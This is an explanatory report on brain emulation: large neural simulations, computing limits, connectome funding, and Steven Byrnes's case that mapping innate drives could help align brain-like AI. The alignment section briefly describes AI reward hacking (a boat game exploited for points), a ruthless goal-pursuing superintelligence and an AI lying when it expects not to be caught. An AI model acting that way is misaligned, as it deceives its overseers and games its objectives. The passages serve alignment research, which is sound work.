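In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute published a model of part of the mouse visual cortex that drew more heavily on data from the area it represented. It has about 52,000 detailed neurons in a column 0.8 millimetres wide, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons so that the detailed ones do not sit at an artificial edge. The researchers estimated cell types and densities from anatomy, and connections from electrical recordings. A set of filters turns any video into the signals the thalamus would send to the cortex.

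The researchers adjusted the connections layer by layer until the firing resembled recordings from living mice, made with Neuropixels, thin probes that detect spikes from hundreds of neurons at once. They compared average firing rates and how strongly neurons preferred particular angles and directions of movement. They also altered the circuit to see which versions fitted best, and used the results to predict how real neurons connect. Independent experiments confirmed some of these predictions, which is better evidence for the model than a match produced by adjusting it. Anton Arkhipov, who leads the institute's modelling, co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues that describes these results.

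A 2023 study showed that a model can match one kind of recording but not another. The model disagreed with measurements of where electric current enters and leaves cells at different depths in the cortex. The researchers improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other visual areas.

In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Arkhipov told GeekWire (2025) that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. Each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows voltages changing within them. However, the neurons have active ion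 channels only around the cell body, which makes the model simpler than the number of compartments suggests.

The team used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of the long-range connections between brain regions. The connection data show which regions send axons where, but not which individual neurons connect. The model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. The developers of Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, list the simulation's main achievements as its size, detail and efficient use of the computer, and do not include a match with recordings of brain activity.

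The University of Electro-Communications (2025), where the lead researchers work, announced that understanding the brain now literally means being able to build one. Arkhipov was more careful, telling GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. He also said that a model of a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. That model would have about 670 times as many neurons as the existing simulation, and if the running time grew in proportion, simulating one second would take about six hours.

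### Simulations with 86 billion neurons

A human brain has far too many neurons to simulate at this level of detail, so human-scale simulations use simpler model neurons. In 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, running 578 times slower than real time. During a simulated eye reflex, one type of neuron fired 50–80 times a second. The range seen in animals is 20–100, which is wide enough to make this an easy test to pass.

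*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of two simulations with 86 billion neurons. The model had leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and it ran on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second.

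The model's large-scale layout came from brain scans of one of the researchers. The team divided the image of his brain into about 24,000 small blocks and assigned neurons to each according to how much grey matter it contained. Another type of scan, which shows bundles of nerve fibres, gave the probability that two blocks were connected, but not the direction of the connection. The wiring between layers within each block of cortex followed measurements from cats. The model could not learn, and the signals between its neurons lacked realistic delays.

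To test the model, Lu and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They fitted a smaller version, with 200 million neurons, to scans of the same man at rest, then transferred the settings to the full model. The correlation between simulated and recorded signals averaged 0.93, which mostly measures how well the fitting worked.

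In a second, more demanding test, one of the researchers looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant they were. The team adjusted the input to the model's primary visual cortex until its activity there matched the recording, then checked whether the rest of the model responded like the rest of the brain. The correlation was 0.98 in the visual region they had fitted, but averaged 0.53 across the brain and only 0.35 in the brainstem. The model's activity also predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.575, which corresponds to a third of their variation.

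The model's input, though, was a signal calculated from the man's own visual cortex rather than the pictures themselves, so it already contained information about what he was looking at. It would be useful to know how well that signal could predict the rest of the scan without the 86 billion simulated neurons. Each block contains 3.6 million neurons on average, and fMRI reduces their activity to one number every 0.8 seconds, so a good match provides almost no information about individual neurons.

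*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Brain scans again determined how many neurons each block contained and how likely two blocks were to connect. The strength and delay of each synapse were random. The researchers simulated a normal brain and one with epilepsy, and plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from each. They describe the epileptic activity as less stable, but do not compare either version with recordings of real neurons. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between such simulations and fMRI.

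### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

Estimates for the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. For each one, a simple model has to store at least which neuron receives the signal, how strong the synapse is and how long the signal takes. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or 5 bytes after rounding up. With 2 bytes for strength and 1 for delay, each synapse takes 8 bytes:

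100 trillion synapses × 8 bytes = 800 terabytes

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, one of the leading AI chips of 2025, has 288 gigabytes of memory. Storing the synapses alone would take about 2,800 of these chips, or 28,000 at the higher estimate. Synapses that learn would need more memory, because the computer would also have to track their recent activity.

The computer then has to find the right synapses in memory whenever a neuron fires. Each of LineShine's nodes, the separate units that make up the machine, can read about 8 terabytes a second from its fastest memory and perform about 120 trillion calculations a second. A node could do about 120 calculations in the time it takes to read one 8-byte synapse, but a simple synapse needs only a few, so most of the node's computing power goes unused. Feng and colleagues' simulation averaged 24 quadrillion calculations a second, about 1% of the theoretical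 maximum for the nodes it used. The mouse simulation on Fugaku ran at about 2% of the speed the computer reaches on a standard benchmark.

Sending spikes between nodes is also inefficient because the messages are too small. On LineShine, the average message was 357 bytes, but network links work best with messages of 4,000–8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues bundled messages that were going the same way. They also used the delays in the model. If a spike isn't due to arrive for several steps, the computer can send it while calculating something else. With these changes, the whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard methods.

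Newer computers will not automatically solve these problems. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, computing speed grows 243-fold in ten years, but memory speed grows only about 10-fold and link speed about 5-fold.

### What a larger simulation proves

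These runs show that existing computers can update 86 billion simple neurons and deliver their spikes, although Lu and colleagues' model does not yet run in real time. A future emulation with similarly simple neurons would therefore not need a new kind of computer. An emulation that needed hundreds of compartments per neuron would be much harder to run.

Feng and colleagues' success also depended partly on not having a real connectome. Their program regenerates a neuron's connections each time that neuron fires, by restarting a random-number generator from the same seed, instead of storing them. In a smaller test, storing the synapses took about three times as much memory. The method works only if the wiring is random and never changes, so a computer could not use it to regenerate a measured connectome and would have to store any changes caused by learning.

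The models with the most neurons also have the least biological detail:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Main basis for the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat cortex | 4.2 million | 3,400 | Shapes of individual neurons |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 2,900 | Cell types and links between regions |
| Lu and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 560 | Brain scans |
| Feng and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 1,200 | Brain scans |

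Lu and colleagues note that a human neuron can have as many as 10,000 synapses. Adding the missing ones would make the simulation larger but not necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows where they belong.

To learn whether a model resembles a brain, researchers have to test its predictions against measurements that they did not use to build it. The models best tested this way, such as Shiu and colleagues' fly model and the digital twin of the mouse visual cortex, are much smaller than the human-scale models. The human-scale models have not passed comparable tests for single neurons, and almost no data exist for such tests. The Allen Institute expects that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre, and that even then scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

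## How much of this work was done for the sake of emulation?

None of the large connectome projects had emulation as its declared purpose. Neuroscience funders, a US intelligence agency and Google paid for them, mostly to learn how brain circuits work or to improve machine learning. Blue Brain, OpenWorm and Eon did set out to build working brains on computers. A few people who wanted emulation built tools that the mapping projects used, most notably Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who designs machines for slicing brain tissue.

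| Work | Stated aim | Who paid or ran it | Emulation motive among those who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | First connectome of a whole fly brain | US BRAIN Initiative, Wellcome | None stated |
| Janelia fly maps | Research on the fly's circuits | Howard Hughes Medical Institute, with Google | Hayworth |
| MICrONS | Better machine learning | US intelligence research agency | None stated |
| Human cortex sample | Learning how human brain cells connect | Harvard and Google | None stated |
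| Google's team | Understanding memory and brain disorders | Google | None stated |
| BRAIN CONNECTS | Showing that a whole mouse map is feasible | NIH | None stated |
| Blue Brain | A digital rodent brain, then a human one | Mainly the Swiss government | Yes, as a scientific tool |
| OpenWorm | A complete model of the worm | Volunteers and academics, with little funding | Yes |
| E11 Bio | Affordable maps of mammalian brains | Philanthropists | Partly |
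| Eon | Emulations and uploads | A private company | Yes |

### What the funders wanted

MICrONS is the clearest case of a brain map made for a purpose other than emulation. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals in January 2015. IARPA promised in *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". It wanted software that could recognise patterns as well as its human analysts, from only a few examples. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million “Apollo Project of the Brain”*, IARPA set aside $100 million for three teams.

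IARPA's *MICrONS* reports that a brain-inspired algorithm beat the state of the art in mid-2019, and that the final algorithms coped better with noisy images. It gives no scores, and the programme is now much better known for its map.

The funder and the scientists who mapped the cubic millimetre wanted different things from it, but neither asked for an emulation. The Allen Institute described its $18.7 million share of the work as a way to learn how the function of cortical networks relates to their wiring. Bae and colleagues present the result as an answer to Francis Crick's 1979 wish.

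NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS programme comes closer to what an emulation would need, because it aims to map a whole mouse brain. A Harvard team mapping the hippocampus received $3.3 million in 2024 to "demonstrate the feasibility of generating a complete synapse-level brain map", according to NIH. The team hopes to find the circuit principles behind memory and navigation. A second team, at the Allen Institute, received $5.6 million that year. It plans to slice half a mouse brain, image all of it coarsely, and image up to 10 cubic millimetres in enough detail to show synapses. According to NIH's summary, the purpose of that project is to uncover the brain's wiring and relate it to cell types.

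The fly maps were meant for fly researchers. Two Princeton laboratories, led by Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung, created FlyWire with money from the BRAIN Initiative, and Wellcome funded their collaborators in Cambridge. Scheffer and colleagues list the benefits they expected from the hemibrain, such as finding a neuron's synaptic partners in seconds instead of months.

Google's reasons are similar. In *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, Jain (2024) writes that connectomes could help explain neurological disorders and how memories form. To handle huge image files, the team also wrote a program called TensorStore, which machine-learning researchers across Google now use.

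Only one of E11 Bio's four targets, brain simulation, is close to emulation, but all four need the same maps. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* says the simulation is meant for brain-inspired AI and AI safety, and lists the other targets as cheaper maps of mammalian brains, maps that include molecules, and new therapies. The organisation began in 2021, and its supporters include Eric and Wendy Schmidt, James Fickel and two family foundations.

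Researchers may also have kept quiet about an interest in emulation. According to Asterisk, the failures of the Human Brain Project gave brain simulation a bad name, so grant applicants would have had good reason not to mention it. In Muehlhauser's (2014) interview, *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects*, Hayworth urges neuroscientists to admit that human emulation is their ultimate goal, though most of them might reject his view. Because applicants may have left out their interest in emulation, a grant summary is better evidence of what a funder would pay for than of what every scientist on the project hoped for.

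### How small the emulation field is

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Including people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, they think the total is probably below 5,000. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary from the same project, says that everyone focused specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room, which suggests a number well below 500. Neither figure comes from a published count, and the answer depends on whether someone who maps fly brains counts as working on emulation.

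The summary puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $500 million a year over the past 20 years. This looks too low unless the definition is very narrow. The BRAIN Initiative's budget alone had grown to $680 million a year by 2023, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. It then fell to $321 million in 2025, and congressional committees proposed raising it by a third for 2026. Emulation is not among the initiative's priorities for the next decade, which are joining up its databases, circuit-specific therapies, human neuroscience, and exchanges between neuroscience and AI.

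No comparable total exists for emulation, but the number of people in the field gives a rough ceiling. If 500 people each cost $150,000 a year, the field would spend $75 million a year, less than a quarter of the BRAIN Initiative's reduced budget. The true figure is probably much lower. The Human Brain Project averaged about €60 million a year for a decade, so it alone may have spent the equivalent of $75 million a year for a while, although much of its money went to work other than simulation.

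The summary's estimate for emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, is in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That equals several years of the field's entire spending, even at the upper bound for annual spending.

### Hayworth's slicing machines

Hayworth has always been open about his motive. In 2011, as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, he told Business Standard, "My personal long-term goal is to upload a human mind into a machine." He had attended the 2007 workshop that led to the emulation roadmap. He also co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which wants hospitals to offer a procedure that preserves the brain's structure after death. In the 2014 interview, he said that he had worked out which technologies were needed to preserve, scan and simulate a person's brain, and that he was working on those.

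At Harvard, he and Jeff Lichtman developed a machine that cuts ultrathin slices of brain and collects them on a tape. Hayworth, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Imaging ATUM ultrathin section libraries with WaferMapper*, report that it could cut enough tissue in a day for a petabyte of images. Their microscopes produced only about a terabyte a day, a thousandth as much, so slicing no longer held them back. Lichtman's laboratory later cut the human cortex sample into more than 5,000 slices about 30 nanometres thick, the kind of job the machine was designed for.

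Hayworth then moved to the Janelia Research Campus, where he worked on microscopes that shave tissue away with an ion beam. These gave the sharpest images but could not image a whole fly brain, which is about 250 micrometres across. *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging* explains that the beam began to remove material unevenly when a sample measured more than 60–100 micrometres in the beam's direction.

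His solution was the "hot knife", a heated and oiled diamond blade that cuts a block of tissue into slabs 20 micrometres thick. Each cut damages only about 20 nanometres of tissue, so software can rejoin the images. The slabs are thin enough for the beam, and several microscopes can image different slabs at once.

Both of the large ion-beam maps of the adult fly used this method:

- For the hemibrain, the team cut about 13 slabs, as *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics* describes. Scheffer and colleagues, who published the map, include Hayworth among more than 100 authors.
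- For the male fly, Berg and colleagues cut the brain into 35 slabs and the nerve cord into 31, and shared them among seven microscopes.

Hayworth, who wanted to upload minds, solved a practical problem for two of the four large fly maps. But Janelia needed a way to divide a fly's brain whether or not anyone there cared about emulation, and the idea of a hot knife came from earlier work with light microscopes, so someone else would probably have adapted it in time. Hayworth seems to have made the solution available sooner, and perhaps improved it, rather than made the maps possible.

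Neuroscience funders did not share the priorities behind his larger plans. In 2014 he proposed dividing a whole mouse brain into cubes about 50 micrometres wide and imaging them with hundreds of inexpensive ion-beam microscopes. He thought this could be done within ten years. Twelve years later, nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at the resolution of those microscopes by any method. The part of his work that did spread met a need fly researchers already had.

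The other two large fly maps, FlyWire and BANC, used much thinner slices and electron microscopes without an ion beam. Zheng and colleagues imaged the FlyWire brain at Janelia too, but they did not need the hot knife, and Hayworth was not a coauthor.

### People who work in both fields

Philip Shiu is the best example of someone who moved from neuroscience to brain emulation. He led the work on the whole-brain fly model published in 2024, co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, and worked on Eon's virtual fly in 2026. This order suggests that the model's success drew him to emulation, rather than that he built the model for the sake of emulation, but the dates do not show what he hoped for while he was building it.

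The emulation report discloses that Shiu owns shares in Eon. This is relevant to its favourable account of fly models, because one of the most prominent models is his and Eon's product depends on it.

The report has other links to mainstream neuroscience. Zanichelli's co-authors include Anton Arkhipov, who leads modelling at the Allen Institute, and Isaak Freeman, who works in a neurobiology group at MIT. The acknowledgements list 39 experts who helped, including Hayworth; Viren Jain and Michał Januszewski of Google; Davi Bock, who helped to image the FlyWire brain; and Eon's chief executive. People who build connectomes evidently talk to people who want emulations, but answering questions for the report is not evidence that these experts share its authors' goals. Two of the report's funders, the Fieldcrest Foundation and the Foresight Institute, did not pay for any of the large maps.

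### What emulation projects take from neuroscience

Emulation projects have taken much more from other fields than they have given back. Eon Systems calls its virtual fly "an integration of previously published components". The connectome, the brain and vision models and the body all came from neuroscience laboratories, and the physics program came from robotics.

OpenWorm also depended on neuroscience. It began with a connectome from Sydney Brenner's laboratory, and Brenner had chosen the worm to study how animals develop. BAAIWorm later reused parts of OpenWorm, but it is also a simulation of the worm.

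Hayworth told Muehlhauser that progress towards emulation over the following decade would probably depend on progress in connectomics, and that it was "ludicrous" to expect significant progress towards a human emulation within ten or twenty years. He also doubted the roadmap's idea that people could emulate a brain without understanding it. He thought neuroscientists would understand the brain deeply long before anyone could copy a human one, and that this understanding would show which details a copy could leave out.

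### Which results emulation goals helped to produce

Blue Brain, OpenWorm and Eon's fly would not exist in anything like their present form without the ambition to build a brain on a computer. Blue Brain produced the detailed model of rat cortex, OpenWorm produced the shared worm simulation, and Eon's fly was a striking demonstration, but none of the three produced a connectome. Blue Brain's founder wanted a digital brain for research, not a copy of a particular person, so its results came from emulation goals only if emulation is defined broadly.

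The case for emulation's influence on the Janelia maps is moderate. Without the hot knife, the hemibrain might have arrived later or covered less of the brain. A delay would have mattered because hundreds of papers have since built on fly connectomes, though it would have mattered less after 2024, when FlyWire's map of the whole brain appeared. Hayworth's tape machine probably contributed to the human cortex sample, but Lichtman's laboratory had its own reasons to build such a machine. It is too early to tell for E11 Bio. Its interest in brain simulation may have helped it attract money, but its barcodes have so far labelled only a small piece of mouse brain.

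Emulation goals seem to have made little or no difference to FlyWire, MICrONS, Google's software or NIH's mouse projects. MICrONS, an intelligence programme, probably influenced later maps more than the emulation field did. Princeton and the Allen Institute, which both held MICrONS contracts, developed CAVE, which people have used to proofread the fly and human maps. The Allen Institute's NIH project also extends the methods it built for MICrONS.

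The fly and mouse connectomes are therefore weak evidence for funding emulation, since researchers would almost certainly have produced most of them anyway. AI researchers can also use them whether or not anyone ever emulates a brain. New maps depend much more on public science budgets than on emulation funding. The BRAIN Initiative's annual budget fell by about $359 million between 2023 and 2025, nearly five times the most that the emulation field is likely to spend.

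## Why might maps of innate drives help to align brain-like AI?

The most developed case for using brain maps in alignment doesn't need an emulation at all. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks people may one day build an AI that learns much as a brain does. He wants to find out how innate drives lead people to care about one another, so that programmers could give such an AI a similar motive. His argument has five steps:

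1. More than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, starts out useless and has to learn everything it does. He calls this the learning subsystem.
2. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. This steering subsystem produces the rewards that shape what a person comes to want.
3. If someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns in a similar way, its programmers will have to write a reward function, the rule that scores events as good or bad.
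4. Human social instincts are the one known example of a reward function that makes such a learner care about others.
5. Researchers should therefore work out the steering subsystem first. Otherwise people may be able to build a powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it kind.

Byrnes himself writes that if his neuroscience is wrong, readers should discard the rest of the argument too.

### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

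Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, compares the newborn cortex to an artificial neural network with random weights. In his view, the cortex can have a lot of innate structure, including its learning rules and the large-scale wiring between areas, but its output is useless to the animal until the cortex has learned something. He says the same of the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex, and of the cerebellum.

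Some of his evidence comes from newborns. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who concluded that the cortex does not control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over only gradually. Infant rats also seem to suckle normally after their cortex is removed. Studies of older babies are harder to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

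The cortex also looks similar throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and movement. A single learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this. When experimenters rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the area that normally handles sound, that area began to process vision.

Another argument concerns the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. Storing even one bit about each cell would take more than 6 gigabytes, and the human genome holds less than 1 gigabyte. The genome could encode a general rule instead of details about each cell, but Byrnes thinks the fine wiring is random. If so, the neurons that receive the mixed signals must learn what those signals mean. The argument is weaker for the cortex, where sensory areas contain orderly maps of the body or the visual field.

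Neuroscientists have not settled how much of the cortex's specialisation is innate. *The Neural Basis of Cognitive Development* (1997) concludes that the developing cortex has little structure specialised for particular kinds of knowledge. Randall O'Reilly's *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* likewise attributes human cognition to years of learning in the cortex. Byrnes expects Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists to disagree with him, because they think evolution gave the cortex specialised circuits.

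The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has also stressed innate wiring. *Machine learning and the need for innate foundations* (2019) explains that he treats evolution as an outer loop of learning that happens before an animal is born. But the blog post adds that only about 1 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons lie outside the cortex and cerebellum, and that innate wiring rules are easier to imagine for those 1 billion. So Zador could be right about the brain as a whole without refuting Byrnes.

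Byrnes's case for alignment would still hold if the cortex had some innate structure, such as edge detectors. It mainly requires that people learn abstract concepts like "honesty", so that no gene can refer to them directly. Innate social circuits in the cortex would be a bigger problem, because studying the hypothalamus and brainstem would then miss part of what makes people care about others.

### Do goals come from a separate part of the brain?

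Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2026) explains why a brain needs innate circuits as well as learned ones. A mouse should run when a dark shape grows larger overhead, because it may be a bird of prey. The genome can't link this response to the visual cortex, since which neurons there come to represent birds depends on what the mouse learns. So the mouse has a second, innate visual system in the brainstem, which detects the shape and triggers the escape.

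Similar circuits produce rewards. Humans and squirrels have similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward gaining status. Byrnes believes that every human motive, including a desire for justice, ultimately comes from such rewards. One of his reasons, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), is that the game-playing program MuZero would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. This example supports his claim about people only if human motivation works in a similar way.

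Adam Marblestone, who co-founded Convergent Research, defends the theory in Asterisk. He writes that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals much less, and he expects neuroscience to help most with those. He also writes that the theory has to explain how an innate circuit that contains no concept of a scientist can make a person feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of a scientist they admire.

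Byrnes proposes a set of learned circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one innate reaction, such as crying or getting goosebumps. It keeps the inputs that improve its prediction and weakens the others. After enough experience, a thought alone can activate the assessor, and the steering subsystem can use its prediction when computing a reward.

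Byrnes expects there to be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. Marblestone points to a possible precedent in the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that signal to different compartments of the mushroom body. He acknowledges that the theory's details are far from validated.

The functions of the two subsystems partly overlap. In mice, winning fights strengthens a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive, so the steering subsystem also changes with experience. Byrnes distinguishes this from learning in the cortex because the circuit stores only one or a few numbers, like a counter, whereas the cortex learns a detailed model of the world. The Thought Assessors blur the boundary more, because they belong to the learning subsystem but help to determine rewards. Researchers would probably need to map both subsystems and the connections between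 them to explain a social reward.

The theory also resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which newer layers grew on top of an ancient reptilian core. Byrnes answers that both of his subsystems are ancient, since the earliest vertebrates had simple versions of both. He thinks the fly's mushroom body is a learning subsystem too.

### The evidence from cell types

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) argues that the brain's cell types fit this division. In 2023, several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sorted neurons into thousands of types, mainly by which genes were active. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the greatest variety of types is in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and other deep regions. Different parts of the cortex mostly share the same types, while most small regions of the hypothalamus and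 brainstem have their own.

Chen and Macosko compare the number of cell types in a region, T, with its number of neurons, N. They describe the relationship as a power law:

T = aN^b

They report that b is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. For example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types if b were 0.2, and 16 times as many if b were 1.2. Their explanation is that a general learning algorithm can grow by repeating the same parts, but each innate behaviour needs its own circuit.

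Much of the variety that the atlases show in some regions may have little to do with rewards. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, for which the brainstem has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. The thalamus is also diverse, although Byrnes says one of its main functions is to take part in the cortex's learning.

The paper is not independent support for the theory either, since Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing.

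### Will AGI need a designed reward function?

Byrnes divides the drives that programmers might give a brain-like AGI into three groups:

| Drives | Examples | Present in people? | Likely in AGI by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps attention to speech | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, hunger | Usually | No |
| New inventions | Increasing a bank balance | No | Yes |

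He puts sympathy in the second group because some sociopaths are highly intelligent. They can understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it, but it doesn't motivate them. A company could therefore build a capable AGI without sympathy, and would probably choose a reward that served its own goals. The AGI might then find unintended ways to earn the reward. Chen and Macosko mention an AI that learned to drive a racing boat in circles, collecting power-ups, because this scored more points than winning the race.

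This reasoning is much less relevant if AGI turns out to be a language model. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are language models, which developers train mainly to predict text and then adjust with example answers and reinforcement learning. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* compares text prediction to a cake, training on example answers to the icing, and reinforcement learning to a cherry on top, though it notes that reinforcement learning may now use more computing power than this comparison suggests.

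In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes accepts that today's language models are mostly not ruthless, because they imitate people. But he thinks imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know. He argues that to build superintelligence, developers will have to either replace language models or modify them to pursue goals by whatever means work. Either way, he expects the result to be ruthless unless someone finds a better reward function.

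Few people in the field share Byrnes's forecast. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. Marblestone concedes that if language models are enough, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for AI safety.

People disagree about how much reinforcement learning already shapes these models. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes guesses that reinforcement learning uses about 20% of training compute but says it provides far less information per hour of computing than imitation does. *RL in Name Only* (2025) partly supports him, arguing that the usual set-up for language models simplifies the problem so much that it hardly needs reinforcement learning methods.

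A reader objected that a small amount of information could still change a model's goals. Byrnes broadly agreed, but replied that imitation shapes goals too. A model trained only on human text might continue "I'm cold" with someone putting on a coat, and once it can use tools, such predictions can become actions. He also argued, in July 2026, that mathematicians could understand the models' new results with existing concepts. AI mathematics has advanced so much since then that those results are weak evidence of where the limit is, or whether there is one.

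AGI could also combine the two approaches. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a researcher who has modelled the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that include the striatum, suggested that language models mainly lack an equivalent of the brain's subcortical areas. If so, AGI might be a language model with such parts added. Research on the steering subsystem could then help even without the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects. But rewards modelled on that subsystem would act on a model that had already learned human concepts and habits from text, so the best design might differ from the brain's.

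### Would human social drives work in an AI?

People may treat each other well for reasons other than innate drives. *Alignment is social* (2025) examines how societies get self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Byrnes could reply that social pressure works only on someone who cares about other people's approval or fears their power, and a superintelligence might do neither.

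*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people constantly simulate what others want and often find it rewarding to satisfy those wants. If so, an AI that simulates people well might already have most of what it needs to care about them. Some sociopaths are a problem for this idea because they predict other people well but use the skill to manipulate them.

Byrnes now treats human drives as a starting point and does not want programmers to copy them exactly. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) focuses on two of them. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that someone admires you, and can develop over time into pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out their hostile counterparts, such as pleasure in an enemy's suffering.

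Sympathy alone could be dangerous in a powerful AI, which might maximise happiness by keeping everyone drugged. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI respect what people want. But both drives developed in creatures with human bodies, cultures and speeds of thought, and he sees several ways they could fail in an AI.

One risk is that the AI would care about the wrong things. People recognise each other partly through innate responses to faces, voices and ways of moving. If an AI responded to different cues, it might be indifferent to humans, or care so much about teddy bears that it devoted resources to them.

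People may be honest partly because they could get caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might be certain that nobody would find out. But some people try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a fictional character, who cannot catch them in the ordinary sense. Byrnes wavered on whether the pride they take in this would last without real social contact, and says he may be able to adjust whatever mechanism makes such contact necessary.

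Innate drives can also fail when surroundings change. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, but climate change has shifted when their food plants grow. The change in surroundings would be much larger for a human-like drive in an AI.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that safe motives need not resemble human ones, as long as the AI behaves safely whenever it has a chance to go rogue. If he is right, human instincts would matter less as a model, but programmers would still need to find a reward function that produces safe behaviour. *Foom & Doom 2* also warns that many reasons for comfort about current language models apply less and less.

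### What a connectome would add

In 2023, Byrnes concluded that faster progress in connectomics would make AGI safer. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, much as an artificial network's weights record what the network has learned. It gives only indirect information about the algorithm that produced the connections in the map.

He thinks that maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be far more useful, because these regions contain hundreds of specialised innate circuits. Scientists have studied some of these circuits closely, such as those for hunger, which are relevant to obesity, but have had little reason to trace most of the others. Cheaper connectomes should therefore speed up research on drives much more than research on learning algorithms.

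This difference matters to Byrnes because he wants scientists to understand the cortex as late as possible, to leave more time for alignment research. He complains that nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms work on learning rather than innate drives. Research on learning is advancing without whole-brain maps. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026) reports that individual neurons in mice receive their own feedback, as units in artificial networks do, and the researchers hope this will help improve brain-inspired AI.

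Connectomes can sometimes reveal how learning works too, as the study of the elephantnose fish showed. That study suggests that combining maps with recordings could speed up research on learning algorithms more than Byrnes expected. It doesn't refute his claim about the cortex, though, because the circuit it examined resembles the cerebellum.

Byrnes also says that a connectome alone would not explain the drives, and that researchers would need follow-up experiments and, ideally, data on neuropeptides and their receptors. He thinks human maps would be best, because he worries that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees. In 2023 he hoped for connectomes of whole primate brains in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s. The 2020s date for primates now looks unrealistic, since nobody has yet imaged even a whole mouse brain in enough detail.

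### The plan to map five brains

Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who leads E11 Bio, have turned the idea into a proposal for the US Congress, published by the think tank IFP. They ask for $30 million a year for five years to set up the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, a temporary research organisation under the National Science Foundation. About $50 million would pay for equipment and $100 million for staff and other running costs. The organisation would map five brains from four species:

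- a male and a female laboratory mouse;
- a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs;
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and closer to primates;
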